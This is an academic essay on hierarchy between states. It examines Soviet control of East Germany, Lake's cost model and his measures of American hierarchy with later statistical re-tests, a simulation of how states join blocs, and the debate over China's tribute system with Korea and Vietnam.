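Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors found East Germany in serious trouble. Ulbricht's government had been forcing farmers into collectives and squeezing private business, and in May it required labourers to do more work for the same pay. People were leaving for the West in large numbers. In early June the Soviet leaders called Ulbricht and two colleagues to Moscow and told them to reverse much of this programme.

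Rudolf Herrnstadt, the editor of the party newspaper, later recalled asking for two weeks to prepare the public for the change. The Soviet high commissioner, Vladimir Semyonov, answered that in two weeks the party might no longer have a state. The party published its new course on 11 June. Moscow had overturned the central domestic policy of a formally separate government in little over a week.

The announcement left the higher work quotas in place. On 16 June building workers in East Berlin went on strike against them, and the next day strikes and demonstrations spread across the country. More than a million people took part, and many demanded free elections. The East German police lost control in several cities, so Soviet commanders declared a state of emergency and sent in tanks. Sixteen Soviet divisions helped put down the uprising. At least 55 people died, and the total may have been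 well over 100.

Ulbricht came out of the crisis stronger, although his policies had helped to cause it. In early July most of the Politburo seemed ready to remove him. But the Soviet leadership had just arrested its security chief, Lavrenti Beria, and accused him of wanting to abandon socialism in East Germany. Removing Ulbricht then might have looked like a concession to both the strikers and Beria. With Moscow behind him, Ulbricht drove Herrnstadt and other critics out of the leadership. The Soviet Union also agreed that East Germany would stop paying reparations at the start of 1954.

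The East German rulers, then, had some bargaining power despite their dependence. Moscow could not easily punish a government that might collapse, and it had to spend more to keep that government in place. The uprising also shows the difference between authority and control fairly clearly. The SED leaders had obeyed the June instructions without any display of force, so they may have accepted a Soviet right to give them. Much of the population did not accept that right, and Moscow needed tanks to make them comply.

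### Lake's cost model

In *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (1996), Lake asks why the United States formed an alliance with Western Europe after 1945 while the Soviet Union built an informal empire in the east, though the two great powers were in similar positions. Lake places both arrangements on a continuum from alliance to empire, according to who holds the rights of residual control, which are the rights to decide whatever an agreement leaves open. For example, if a treaty doesn't cover a newly invented type of missile, each member of an alliance decides whether to allow it on its own soil, but in an informal empire the leader decides for the subordinate too.

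The idea comes from the economics of firms. Wikisum's *Lake*, a set of student notes on the article, compares states to businesses that can trade once, sign a long-term contract or merge. A car maker that buys its only brake supplier no longer has to worry that the supplier will demand a higher price at a bad moment, but it then has to manage a brake factory.

Similarly, a leader worries that its partners may do less than their share, abandon it, drag it into a war or force it to renegotiate. Lake calls such behaviour opportunism and argues that the expected loss from it falls as hierarchy increases. But governing then takes more resources, because the leader has more to monitor and must either compensate the subordinate for submitting or coerce it.

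In simplified notation, the leader chooses the degree of hierarchy that makes this sum smallest:

total cost = *p(h)L* + *G(h)*

Here *h* is the degree of hierarchy, *p(h)* is the chance that the partner defects at that degree, *L* is the leader's loss if it does, and *G(h)* is the cost of governing. The formula reduces every kind of opportunism to defection and treats the costs as known, whereas leaders in Lake's theory have to estimate them. The figures below are invented.

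| Arrangement | Chance of defection, *p* | Cost of governing, *G* | Total if *L* = 100 | Total if *L* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.5 | 5 | 55 | 25 |
| Informal empire | 0.1 | 30 | 40 | 34 |
| Empire | 0.05 | 60 | 65 | 62 |

If the leader would lose 100 from a defection, an alliance has an expected loss of 50 and a governing cost of 5, for a total of 55. Informal empire has a governing cost of 30 but cuts the expected loss to 10, so its total of 40 is the lowest. If the leader would lose only 40, an alliance has the lowest total, at 25. With these figures, the leader switches from alliance to informal empire once the loss from a defection, *L*, passes 62.5. Full empire has the lowest total only when *L* is above 600, because it doubles the governing cost of informal empire and lowers the risk of defection by only five percentage points.

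Lake argues that the United States had little reason to fear defection, because Western Europe depended on it, and that ruling the region would have meant turning on its own allies. The Soviet Union, by contrast, faced a high risk of defection because, according to Wikisum, most of its new partners feared it more than they feared the West, and many had welcomed Nazi Germany as a counterweight to it. Governing them cost comparatively little, since the Red Army had already occupied Eastern Europe while fighting Germany, and until 1956 the Soviet Union took considerable resources out of the region.

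The explanation fits East Germany well. If the country had defected, the result would probably have been a united Germany on the American side, only a few years after a German invasion that killed some 27 million Soviet citizens. The explanation also shows why Moscow did not annex East Germany the way it had annexed the Baltic states. Local communists could run most things more cheaply than Moscow could, and annexation would have added little security.

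The risk of defection depended partly on Soviet behaviour, which complicates Lake's theory. After years of reparations and political arrests, East Germans had more reason to want to leave than they would have had under a milder arrangement. Soviet control made defection harder, but it also created part of the risk it guarded against. Lake acknowledged that the theory would be very hard to test. His variables are difficult to measure, they depend on what leaders expected, and nobody can observe what a different arrangement would have cost.

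### The end of Soviet support in 1989

East Germany became more expensive for Moscow over time. Valerie Bunce's *Empire strikes back* (1985) traces how the whole Eastern bloc changed from a Soviet asset into a liability. From the mid-1950s, the bloc's governments were under pressure to keep their economies growing quickly and to let people consume more. Much of this pressure fell on Moscow because it had a monopoly on economic resources and political authority in the bloc. By the late 1960s, the East European and Soviet elites had agreed to seek relief through trade and finance with the capitalist world. In 1981, with its own economy in difficulty, the Soviet Union decided to cut its yearly oil deliveries to East Germany from 19 million tonnes to 17 million. Honecker protested that this endangered the foundations of his state. West German banks lent East Germany nearly 2 billion marks in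 1983 and 1984, so by then the SED relied on its main rival for part of its income.

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985 and began to reform the Soviet system. Adomeit rejects the popular story that Gorbachev pressed Honecker to do the same and warned him, on a visit in October 1989, that history punishes those who come too late. Gorbachev never used those exact words. Apart from some cryptic remarks on that visit, he praised East Germany's economy and social policies in his private talks with Honecker. He even compared its political development favourably with that of Hungary and Poland, which were reforming.

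Gorbachev withdrew the promise of force. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the East German police let the march go ahead. Eight days later the Politburo removed Honecker, after one of the plotters had told Gorbachev of the plan. His successor, Egon Krenz, flew to Moscow at the start of November and told Gorbachev that East Germany was in a sense the Soviet Union's child. He asked, in effect, whether the Soviet Union still acknowledged paternity. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and East Germany ceased to exist less than a year later.

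Lake's model can explain why Moscow's interest in the arrangement weakened. In the invented example with *L* at 100, informal empire stops being the best choice once its governing cost rises from 30 to more than 45. The loss from defection may also have fallen, since Soviet nuclear weapons made a German invasion very unlikely. In September 1990 West Germany agreed to compensate Moscow with 12 billion marks, mostly towards withdrawing and rehousing Soviet troops, and to lend it another 3 billion without interest.

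But the model suggests that a leader in this position should move down the scale to an alliance, and none was available, because East Germans were almost certain to choose West Germany once they could choose. If the chance of defection under an alliance is 1 instead of 0.5, the alliance costs 105, and informal empire costs less until its governing cost passes 95. With governing costs still at 30, the alliance would cost less only if the loss from defection fell below about 28. To explain the decision, one has to suppose that Gorbachev thought losing East Germany mattered far less than his predecessors had. That may well be true, but it is a change in what the leader wanted, which the model takes as given. The timing also fits the model poorly, because the costs had been growing for decades and Moscow gave up control only after its own leadership had changed.

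Wendt and Friedheim's account better explains the speed of the collapse. Rulers who owed both their office and their sense of purpose to Moscow had no other source of support when Moscow stopped protecting them. Krenz's appeal sounds as if he could not imagine his state without its patron. It also matters that the plotters informed Gorbachev before acting, much as Honecker's allies had written to Brezhnev in 1971, even though Gorbachev was no longer choosing East Germany's leaders.

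The account has more trouble with the years just before. East German leaders resisted Moscow's reforms, and in November 1988 they stopped distributing *Sputnik*, a Soviet magazine that had become too outspoken for them. If Soviet authority had shaped what they wanted, one might have expected them to follow when Moscow changed course. A defender could reply that they had become loyal to the older Soviet system and not to whoever governed in Moscow. This is reasonable, but if the same identity can lead to either obedience or defiance, it explains little unless one can say in advance which to expect. Self-interest explains both more simply, since the SED needed Soviet troops and had good reason to fear Soviet reforms. The East German rulers' dependence also does not explain why the Soviet Union stopped supporting them.

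Both accounts concentrate on governments. Kopstein (2010), in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, argues that everyday resistance by factory workers wore the state down over four decades. This helps explain why the regime was weak and costly to support, but not why it survived until 1989. In June 1953, more than a million people protested against the SED, and Soviet tanks saved it. The 1989 Leipzig march was less than a tenth of that size, and Soviet tanks did not intervene.

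## The United States and its allies since 1945: hierarchy measured

West Germany also had hundreds of thousands of foreign soldiers stationed there during the Cold War, and it accepted limits on its army that Britain or France would have refused. But its citizens could vote against these arrangements. The Social Democrats opposed joining the American alliance until 1960, and voters kept electing governments that supported membership. Western Europe is therefore a better place than the Caribbean or Eastern Europe to look for authority that the subordinate side accepted. Scholars also have half a century of data on the hierarchy it belongs to.

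### Protection on conditions

In the late 1940s American troops occupied part of West Germany and so protected it. Lake points out that they also protected its neighbours from the Soviet Union and from a German revival, and that the neighbours got this protection for free. American officials feared that the Europeans would leave the cost of their defence to the United States, which economists call free riding. The United States extended its commitment to the whole region in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO, and attached conditions.

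Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty calls for "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". The Europeans took this as a promise of American weapons and money, and the Americans took it as a promise that the Europeans would do their share. In an annual review, each government had to explain publicly why it had missed its defence targets. A 1949 American law required countries receiving military aid to grant the United States bases and operating rights. The supreme commander of the allied forces in Europe was always an American general who reported to the president.

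German rearmament gave Washington more leverage. France and other countries that Germany had recently occupied did not want a new German army. The United States tied its own troop commitment to German rearmament and threatened to rearm West Germany by itself if the allies would not agree to do it within NATO. West Germany joined NATO in 1955, placed its combat forces under NATO command and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The new German army could hardly fight alone, but its presence gave West Germany's neighbours a strong reason to keep the Americans in Europe.

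These arrangements gave the United States a large say in how its allies would fight the Soviet Union. It had less say on other matters, because NATO decides by consensus. In 1962 West German steel firms had contracts to supply large pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. At Washington's urging, NATO's council recommended an embargo, and Konrad Adenauer's government made the firms break their contracts, although much of the West German parliament objected. Britain refused to follow the recommendation.

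France left NATO's command without suffering much for it. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from the command and told the Americans to close their bases in France. The Americans were gone in about a year. France stayed in the alliance, faced no sanctions, and rejoined the command in 2009. By contrast, when Hungary announced in November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet troops crushed its government within days. But France had advantages that most American allies lacked. It had its own nuclear weapons, and the American army in West Germany still stood between it and the Soviet Union. The same choice would have done West Germany far more harm.

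In his 1996 article, Lake classed this arrangement as an alliance, at the least hierarchical end of his continuum. By 2009 he was writing of America's "nominal allies" and comparing Western Europe to Latin America as a sphere of influence. The same treaties and bases can evidently be described either way. With his index, Lake tries to replace such labels with measurements.

### How the index works

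The index covers only American hierarchy, from 1950 to 2000. Lake gives each country two security scores and two economic scores, and divides each score by the highest value any country had in 1995.

| Part of the index | What Lake measures | Highest value in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops (security) | American troops in the country, divided by its population | Panama |
| Alliances (security) | 1 divided by the number of the country's allies that are not also American allies; zero if it has no alliance with the United States | Nearly all countries in the Americas and Western Europe |
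| Currency (economic) | Four steps, from a floating currency to a currency board or adoption of the dollar | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade (economic) | Trade with the United States as a share of national income, minus the same shares for Britain, China, France and Russia; never below zero | Canada |

The security scores count troops because troops let the United States both push and restrain their host. American forces in South Korea would bring the United States into a war that North Korea started, but they also made it harder for South Korea to start one. A country whose allies are all American allies has nobody outside that group with a duty to help it. Lake calls alliances with countries outside the group independent alliances, and treats them as evidence that a country has an alternative to relying on the United States.

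In 1995, South Korea had about 36,000 American troops and 45 million people, or 0.8 troops per thousand people. Panama had about 2.6 per thousand, so South Korea's troop score is 0.8 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.3. South Korea's only defence treaty was with the United States. Lake counts every state as its own ally to avoid dividing by zero, so South Korea's alliance score is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The two scores add up to 1.3. Lake then divides by the highest total, Panama's 2, which gives South Korea a security score of about 0.65.

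If South Korea had also had a defence treaty with one country outside the American network, its alliance score would have been 1 ÷ 2 and its total about 0.4. If every American soldier had left instead, its total would still have been 0.5. It is hard to believe that one treaty, which might never have been used, would have weakened American authority more than the departure of 36,000 troops. The result comes from giving the two parts equal weight, and the only justification for doing so is simplicity.

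The index also misses some close relationships. Its alliance measure counts only formal alliances, so Israel, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait score zero on it, a fault Lake acknowledges. Canada ranks as the most economically subordinate country, although its currency floated. Yet Canada traded with Cuba throughout the American embargo and stayed out of the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. Its score seems to reflect its location next to the world's largest economy more than obedience.

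Still, the geographical pattern is believable. Lake finds American security hierarchy mainly in the Americas, Western Europe and a few countries of East Asia and the Pacific. He finds almost none in South Asia, southern Africa and the former Soviet region throughout the half-century, or in the Middle East outside the 1950s and the years after 1990. Even at its widest, this hierarchy was far from covering the world.

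The two kinds of hierarchy also changed separately. In the 1950s most Western European countries fixed their currencies to the dollar and depended heavily on American trade. By 1975 the United States had itself given up much of its economic authority by abandoning the fixed exchange rates, largely for domestic reasons. Its economic hierarchy in Western Europe had vanished, but its troops and alliances remained.

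### The four findings

Lake reports that subordinate states spend a smaller share of national income on defence than other states and are more open to trade, especially with other subordinates of the same leader. Lake also reports that the leader is more likely to help them in an international crisis, and that they are more likely to join its wars. According to Lake's *Data* page, the underlying records include yearly figures for each country, data on pairs of countries, two catalogues of international crises and a set of wartime coalitions.

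The defence result is central to Lake's theory because it suggests that subordinates get something for the freedom they give up. A government that trusts its protector can use the money it saves on defence for schools or tax cuts. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake concludes that "hierarchy matters and subordination pays". The crisis result suggests that the leader also keeps its side of the bargain.

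The trade result is harder to interpret. Lake's explanation is that states are more willing to risk depending on foreign suppliers when a leader keeps the peace and enforces common rules. But the economic index includes trade with the United States, so an open economy tends to score higher for that reason alone. The association with the security index is better evidence because that index does not include trade.

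Joining a leader's wars looks most like obedience, because subordinates often have no immediate interest in the conflict. Nearly all the Latin American states followed the United States into the two world wars. Lake admits that most such contributions are symbolic, but adds that no government declares war lightly. Once a country has let in the leader's forces, it sometimes has little choice about being involved. When American forces attacked Iraq from Saudi Arabia in 1991, they made their host a target for retaliation.

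The pattern also has large exceptions. President Lyndon Johnson repeatedly asked Britain for troops in Vietnam, even a token force, but Britain sent none, while South Korea had about 50,000 soldiers there at the peak. In 2003 Germany refused to join the invasion of Iraq but let the United States use American bases in Germany to support it. So the authority that Lake measures raises the chance that an ally will follow, but an important ally can still refuse and remain an ally.

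### Testing the index again

The political scientist Miles Williams used Lake's published data to repeat the defence test in a set of course notes, *Rules and Enforcement*. Williams replaced Lake's linear regression with a quasi-Poisson model, which suits defence spending better because a few countries spend far more than the rest and some records are zero. The model controls for each country's wealth, military capabilities, degree of democracy and other allies, and for whether it was in a military dispute that year.

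The coefficient on security hierarchy is -1.46. In this kind of model, one finds the effect of a change by multiplying it by the coefficient and raising *e* (about 2.718) to the result. A rise of 0.5 in the security index therefore multiplies expected defence spending by

*e*^(-1.46 × 0.5) = *e*^(-0.73) ≈ 0.48

A country that would otherwise spend 4 per cent of its national income on defence would spend about 1.9 per cent. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 0.50 and a 95 per cent confidence interval running from about 21 per cent less spending to about 71 per cent less. The whole interval is consistent with Lake's prediction of lower spending. For comparison, being in a military dispute is associated with roughly twice the spending.

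The economic index has a coefficient of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.24, so it has no clear effect in either direction. Lake had found the same. According to *Rules and Enforcement*, he thought he might have measured economic hierarchy badly, or that economic subordination might bring no promise of protection. The second explanation seems likely. A country that adopts the dollar gets American monetary policy, but that gives it little reason to expect American military protection. Dependence on a leader's money or markets may therefore lack the benefit that makes military subordination attractive.

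Williams also tested whether subordinate states start fewer militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. The security index again has a clear effect, with a coefficient of -0.96, while the economic coefficient of -0.21 is not statistically significant. A country at the bottom of the security index has a predicted chance of up to 8 per cent of starting a dispute in a given year. The chance falls to about 3 per cent at a score of 1, which was Panama's in 1995, and to under 1 per cent at scores between 2 and 3. Scores that high are rare, but they are possible because the index is scaled to 1995 values, which other years could exceed.

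Lake also finds that North America and Western Europe, where American hierarchy is high, have been more peaceful than South Asia, the Middle East and southern Africa, where it is low. If hierarchy is the reason, some of the peace people credit to shared values or cooperation among equals would have begun with a dominant state that kept its subordinates in order. But Lake compares only eight regions, and they differ in many other ways. He also notes an exception, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which developed its own security cooperation almost entirely outside American hierarchy.

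### What the scores may really measure

Panama's top security score in 1995 is awkward for a measure of authority, since American forces had overthrown its ruler six years earlier. Iraq in 2007 would be an even stranger case, with about 170,000 American troops for some 28 million people, or 6 per thousand, more than twice Panama's figure. Even with no formal alliance, its security score would have exceeded 1, the highest score in Lake's scheme for 1995. Lake argues that his indicators capture legitimate ties because subordinate states have some choice about them and fit American forces into their own defence plans. That describes Britain or Norway well but an occupied country poorly, and one cannot distinguish the two cases by counting soldiers.

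Causation is also uncertain. A country may seek American protection because it already wants to spend little on defence, and the United States may prefer to protect countries that are already safe. But troops often go to dangerous places, where governments spend more on their armies, which would make the effect of American protection look smaller than it is.

Geography makes these problems worse. Subordinate states cluster together, so countries should ideally be compared within the same region, which statisticians do by allowing each region its own average. When Lake does this, the effects of hierarchy typically stop being statistically significant. He doesn't take this as a sign that the findings are fragile, because he thinks hierarchy works partly through the region, so controlling for region removes some of the effect he wants to measure. He may be right, but the figures would look much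 the same if South American countries spent little on defence simply because they had few dangerous neighbours.

*Regions of Hierarchy and Security* (Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen, 2017) addressed the regional problem by measuring both the American troops in each country and the average number in the countries around it. It used 6,052 yearly observations of countries between 1950 and 2005, and separated NATO members, other American allies and countries with no American alliance. If troops bring protection and protection saves money, all three groups should spend less on defence as more troops arrive.

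Only countries without an alliance spent less when more American troops arrived, and only if there were also some American troops in the surrounding countries. This effect was no longer statistically significant after the Cold War. NATO members spent more when more American troops arrived, provided that the surrounding countries had an average of at least about 3,000. Other allies did not change their spending. Allen and colleagues also found that unallied countries that hosted few American troops spent more when American forces built up around them, probably because some of them felt threatened.

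Allen and colleagues use Egypt to illustrate the savings. The number of American troops there rose from 136 in 1979 to more than 1,000 in 1982, and by the 1990s defence spending had fallen from about 4 per cent of national income to just over 1 per cent. But Egypt had made peace with Israel in 1979, after four major wars in three decades, and that alone could explain a large cut.

The NATO result does not refute Lake's theory, because Washington had asked its European allies to spend more from the beginning, so allies that raised their budgets were complying and those that cut them were free riding. The demand still had an effect in June 2025, when NATO members agreed under pressure from President Donald Trump to aim for 5 per cent of national income by 2035, although Spain insisted that it could manage with much less. But this makes defence spending an unreliable test. If authority can explain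 both a rise and a fall, researchers need a separate record of what the leading state asked for to tell whether allies obeyed.

Kurz (2013), in *Shared Norms, Hierarchical Maintenance, and International Hierarchy*, came closer to testing obedience, using data on American hierarchies up to 2010 to examine whether sanctions, military interventions and foreign aid made subordinate states more compliant. They seldom did. Hierarchy was associated with shared norms, by which Kurz means similarities in government, economic system, religion, ideology and culture. Perhaps many of America's subordinates follow it because they want similar things, and need little reward or punishment. In that case, the index partly measures agreement, which can disappear when either country elects a different government.

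### How the threat of war creates hierarchies

Most of these studies take a hierarchy as given and look for its effects, though Kurz also asked whether shared norms help to create one. *Hierarchy and war* (2024), by Van Beek, Lopate and colleagues, examines both how the threat of war leads states to join a hierarchy and how membership then affects war. The study, which the conflict researcher Bear Braumoeller helped to design before his death, is a computer simulation of 200 states. Three are potential leaders, and the rest may join one of them or stay independent.

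States in the simulation have material interests, such as territory, and preferences about how countries should be governed. The further apart two states are, the more likely they are to have a dispute. One of them then makes a demand, and the other either accepts it or fights. Suppose they are arguing over something worth 100 and have equal chances of winning a war. Fighting is then worth 50 to each, minus its losses from the fighting. If the second state's losses would be 20, fighting is worth only 30 to it, so it will give up as much as 70 to avoid war. The first state would like to demand exactly 70, but it knows the other's likely losses only roughly, so it sometimes demands too much and the other fights.

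A leader helps its members in two ways. It raises the cost of fighting them, so if the second state's cost goes from 20 to 30, a member can demand 80. It also shares intelligence, so that members misjudge their opponents less often. In return they pay what van Beek and colleagues call tribute, which may take the form of bases, votes at the United Nations or changes of policy. The price is

tribute = (*T* − *z*) × *d*

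where *T* is the full price, *z* is the member's strategic value to the leader, and *d* is the distance between their preferences about government. With invented figures of *T* = 10, *z* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, a state pays 4. If it has oil or a useful harbour that raises *z* to 6, it pays 2. This is how the model accounts for the favourable terms that Saudi Arabia gets from the United States despite a very different form of government. But the formula also implies that a state with exactly the leader's preferences pays nothing, which fits poorly with NATO, where fellow democracies provided bases and large armies.

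In each round, every state works out whether it would do better with one of the leaders or alone, given what the others have chosen. Disputes and wars follow, and then the states choose again. Memberships usually settle within 10 to 20 rounds. The researchers then change one feature of the model, let memberships settle again and compare the results over 200 runs.

In the simulation, more states join a hierarchy when the cost of war rises or when states are less certain about that cost. Membership then reduces the number of wars between states with the same leader. This would explain why hierarchies often form after great wars, when governments have just learned how costly fighting can be. It also fits Finland and Sweden joining NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Demand for protection should fall as the memory of a major war fades, and the simulation suggests that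 a new one then becomes more likely.

The simulation also offers an explanation for the many conflicts between rival blocs. When disputes in the simulation are mainly about how countries should be governed, like-minded states choose the same leader, and states that were already likely to fight choose different ones. This sorting means that more of the wars take place between blocs, but it does not increase the total number of wars. On this account, hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union at least partly caused the division of Europe into blocs.

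These results affect how to read the earlier statistics. If states seek protection when they are in danger, a simple comparison between protected and unprotected states will make protection look less effective than it is, as van Beek and colleagues warn. This bias gives some support to Williams's finding on disputes, since the true effect could be larger than his estimate. But a simulation cannot show how large the bias is in the real data. This one also leaves out coercion by the leader and assumes that leaders keep their promises, simplifications that are fair for Norway in 1949 but would be poor for Nicaragua or Hungary.

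This model explains NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse more easily than Lake's bargain between one leader and one subordinate does. Membership is worth more when many other states belong, because a country that leaves has to deal with a large bloc from the outside. Members may therefore stay even after the leader's help has declined so far that they would no longer join. A government that left NATO in 1992 would have given up an alliance with more than a dozen states, with no comparable group to join.

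By the same reasoning, there may be a limit to how far a hierarchy can grow. A hierarchy attracts members partly by helping them drive harder bargains with outsiders, and each new member leaves one fewer outsider. Van Beek and colleagues find that this incentive weakens as membership grows. A leader that already had most of the world behind it would have less of this advantage to offer its members, though the few states still outside would face a stronger bloc.

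## Imperial China and its tributaries: hierarchy by rank and ritual

The emperors of China claimed to head a wider hierarchy than any American president has. In principle, the emperor was the Son of Heaven and outranked every other ruler on earth, but most of the kings who accepted a lower rank governed their own countries as they liked. This arrangement lasted through the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1912) dynasties, so it is a good test of whether one state can rank above nearly all the states it deals with while governing few of their affairs.

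### How tribute worked

Historians call the arrangement the tribute system, though some doubt that it was ever a single system. A foreign king who wanted regular relations with China asked the emperor for investiture, a formal recognition that he was his country's legitimate ruler. In return, the king called himself the emperor's subject in his letters and sent embassies on a schedule that China set. He also dated his letters by the Chinese calendar, which named years after the reigning emperor's era, so he acknowledged the emperor's reign each time he wrote a date.

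At court, the envoys performed the kowtow, kneeling three times and touching their heads to the ground nine times in all, and then presented goods from their country. According to China Hands' *Evolutionary History of the Chinese Tributary System* (2025), the emperor's return gifts of silk and gold were often worth more than the tribute. Members of the embassy could also trade under licence. For much of the Ming period, private overseas trade was illegal, so a tribute mission was the main lawful way to trade with China by sea.

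*War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reports that Vietnam sent 74 missions to the Ming and then 42 to the Qing between 1644 and 1839, or about one every four years overall. A mission could include hundreds of people, who travelled for months and then typically spent six months in Beijing. China allowed higher-ranked countries to send missions more often and gave them better trading rights. Korea ranked highest and usually sent more than one mission a year.

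### What Beijing could decide in Korea

Korea under the Chosŏn dynasty (1392–1910) is the usual model of a loyal tributary. The king made the laws, appointed the ministers, collected the taxes and commanded the army, and in normal times China kept no governor or garrison there. Beijing mainly decided matters of form, such as the king's title and how he dated his letters.

The Chinese court could also withhold recognition. The Ming repeatedly refused to recognise Prince Kwanghae as heir to the Korean throne because he was a younger son. He became king anyway in 1608, and the Ming invested him the following year. A king with rivals at home had reason to worry about such a delay, but Koreans still chose the king.

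Some Chinese demands went well beyond ritual. The political scientist Victoria Hui (2023), in *‘Getting Asia right’*, notes that the Ming copied the Mongol practice of demanding people as tribute, along with large amounts of goods. In 1388 the Ming also claimed land in northern Korea that the previous dynasty had recovered from the Mongols. The Korean commander sent to fight for it overthrew his own government instead. He founded the Chosŏn dynasty and pledged submission to the Ming, and in exchange Korea kept the land.

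The Ming did protect Korea when Japan invaded in 1592. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just unified Japan, planned to conquer China by way of Korea, and a Ming army helped to drive his troops out. David Kang, an American political scientist who has written the best-known defence of the tribute system, points out in the ChinaTalk interview *Asia's Great Power Wars* that the Ming could then have annexed Korea. Their troops went home within about a year, although the Koreans wanted them to stay.

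The Manchus, a people from north-east of China who founded the Qing dynasty, treated Korea more harshly. They invaded in 1627 and again in the winter of 1636–37. Under the terms of 1637, Korea had to send two princes as hostages, supply troops for Manchu campaigns, stop building fortifications and return refugees from Manchuria. These terms made Korea a protectorate on Lake's security scale. Korean musketeers fought for the Qing against Russians in 1654 and 1658.

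The Koreans performed much the same rituals for the Qing as they had for the Ming, but many of them considered the Manchus barbarians. Korean scholars privately kept dating their writings by the last Ming emperor's era, and in 1704 the king built an altar to the Ming emperors in his palace grounds. The Ming had probably had some authority in Korea, while the Qing at first had mostly control, but an observer could not have told this from the rituals alone.

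The Qing gradually eased its demands, and for most of the eighteenth century it left Korea largely alone. It reasserted control when Japan and the Western powers arrived. In 1882 Qing troops landed in Korea and abducted the king's father. In *Tradition, Treaties, and Trade*, Larsen (2008) compares Qing conduct in these decades with that of other nineteenth-century imperialists and describes the relationship as an informal empire. Korea was still officially a tributary, so the same formal status covered both Korean control of its own affairs and Qing military intervention.

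### Kang's argument that rank kept the peace

Kang argues that the four main states of East Asia seldom fought each other because they agreed on their ranks. China ranked highest, and Korea, Vietnam and Japan did not claim to be its equals. A state that acknowledged its place could run its own affairs and had little reason to fear conquest. The four also shared a written language and many Confucian ideas about government, so they could understand each other's signals and settle disputes peacefully.

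Kang (2014), in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?*, counts only two wars among these four states between 1368 and 1841. China invaded Vietnam in 1407 and held it until 1428, and Japan invaded Korea from 1592 to 1598. In the same 473 years, Chinese records list 331 uses of force against outsiders:

| Opponent or type | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Central Asian peoples | 244 | 74% |
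| Pirates | 61 | 18% |
| Large-scale battles between states | 26 | 8% |

The Vietnamese court's own history also supports this. Kang and colleagues found 279 violent incidents in it between 1365 and 1789, more than two-thirds of them internal. They give two totals for the years with interstate war, 27 and 39, but both are lower than the 56 years with internal revolts and the 64 with struggles over who would rule.

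They also describe the two wars between China and Vietnam, which both began when a Vietnamese royal family that had lost power asked China for help. In the first, the Ming went on to annex the country, even though the dynasty's founder had named Vietnam among 15 states that his descendants should not invade. Lê Lợi, who led the Vietnamese resistance, beat a Ming army of 100,000 in 1427 and promptly offered to pay tribute. In 1788 the Qing sent troops to restore the Lê dynasty. The rebel leader Nguyễn Huệ drove them out and then sent apologies, tribute and words of submission. Kang and colleagues take such behaviour as evidence that the hierarchy was legitimate. The victors may also have submitted because it was much easier than fighting a second Chinese army.

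### The wars outside the count

Hui objects that Kang gets his low total by leaving wars out. Kang lists six major wars for the period but counts only two. Of the other four, the Opium War with Britain is outside his question. He excludes the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea, and the long Qing conquest of Xinjiang and Tibet because he classes the Manchus and Mongols as nomads. But once the Manchus ruled in Beijing, writers who share his view usually treat them as China and as the leaders of Confucian East Asia. Kang's list also omits the Qing war in Vietnam in 1788.

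Kang's own data support part of this criticism. His figures for China show no conflicts with East Asian states under the Qing, but his figures for Korea count 75 incidents from the Manchu invasions as interstate war. The later article on Vietnam also classifies the fighting of 1788–89 as war. Adding that war and the two Manchu invasions of Korea raises the total from two to five in 473 years. That is still very few compared with Europe, so the claim of unusual peace among these four states holds, though it is weaker for the Qing period than Kang suggests.

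The frontier matters more than Korea for judging the system as a whole, and it was much less peaceful. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghar Mongols, a people of about 600,000, in a campaign that Hui calls genocidal. The Qing also invaded Burma four times in the 1760s.

Kang has never denied the frontier violence. Hui's *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* quotes his reply that the peace was "limited to relations among the major states". He wants to explain why those states did not fight, and thinks scholars have spent too long on the places where people did. In the ChinaTalk interview, he suggests that the steppe peoples fought China because they liked their own way of life and did not want Chinese institutions, though he says he is not a specialist on them.

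One of the hosts then asked about Yunnan, in the south-west, where China absorbed kingdoms that were not nomadic. Kang compared this to the westward expansion of the United States, in which an organised state pushed into less organised lands until it met a strong neighbour or a mountain range. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on strength and geography and hardly on culture.

### Military power and performed deference

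The same difficulty arises with Korea and Vietnam, because China was so much larger than either. *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) argues that the system was mainly a product of power. When another state was as powerful as China, China treated it as an equal. In 1005 the Song dynasty made a treaty with the Liao, an empire founded by the Khitan people of the steppe, in which each side recognised the other's ruler as an emperor. The Song were as Confucian as the Ming, so culture cannot explain why they gave up their claim to higher rank. The treaty also kept the peace for more than a century, so peace was possible without one ruler ranking above the other.

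Kang accepts that China's neighbours always had to find a way to live with its overwhelming power, but he thinks power alone predicts the wrong behaviour. Most realist theories predict that China would conquer its neighbours or that they would arm and ally against it. Kang and colleagues found almost no sign that Vietnam fortified its northern border, and little discussion at the Chinese court of conquering Vietnam after the Ming withdrew. Champa, a kingdom to Vietnam's south, asked China for help against Vietnam rather than joining Vietnam against China. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, therefore credit the stability to a cultural consensus as well as to unequal power.

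Korea fits this account less well than Vietnam. As Hui points out, the Chosŏn court formally adopted its policy of "serving the great" when it heard that the Ming had invaded Vietnam. King T'aejong told his officials to serve the Ming with complete integrity and also to strengthen the fortifications and store supplies.

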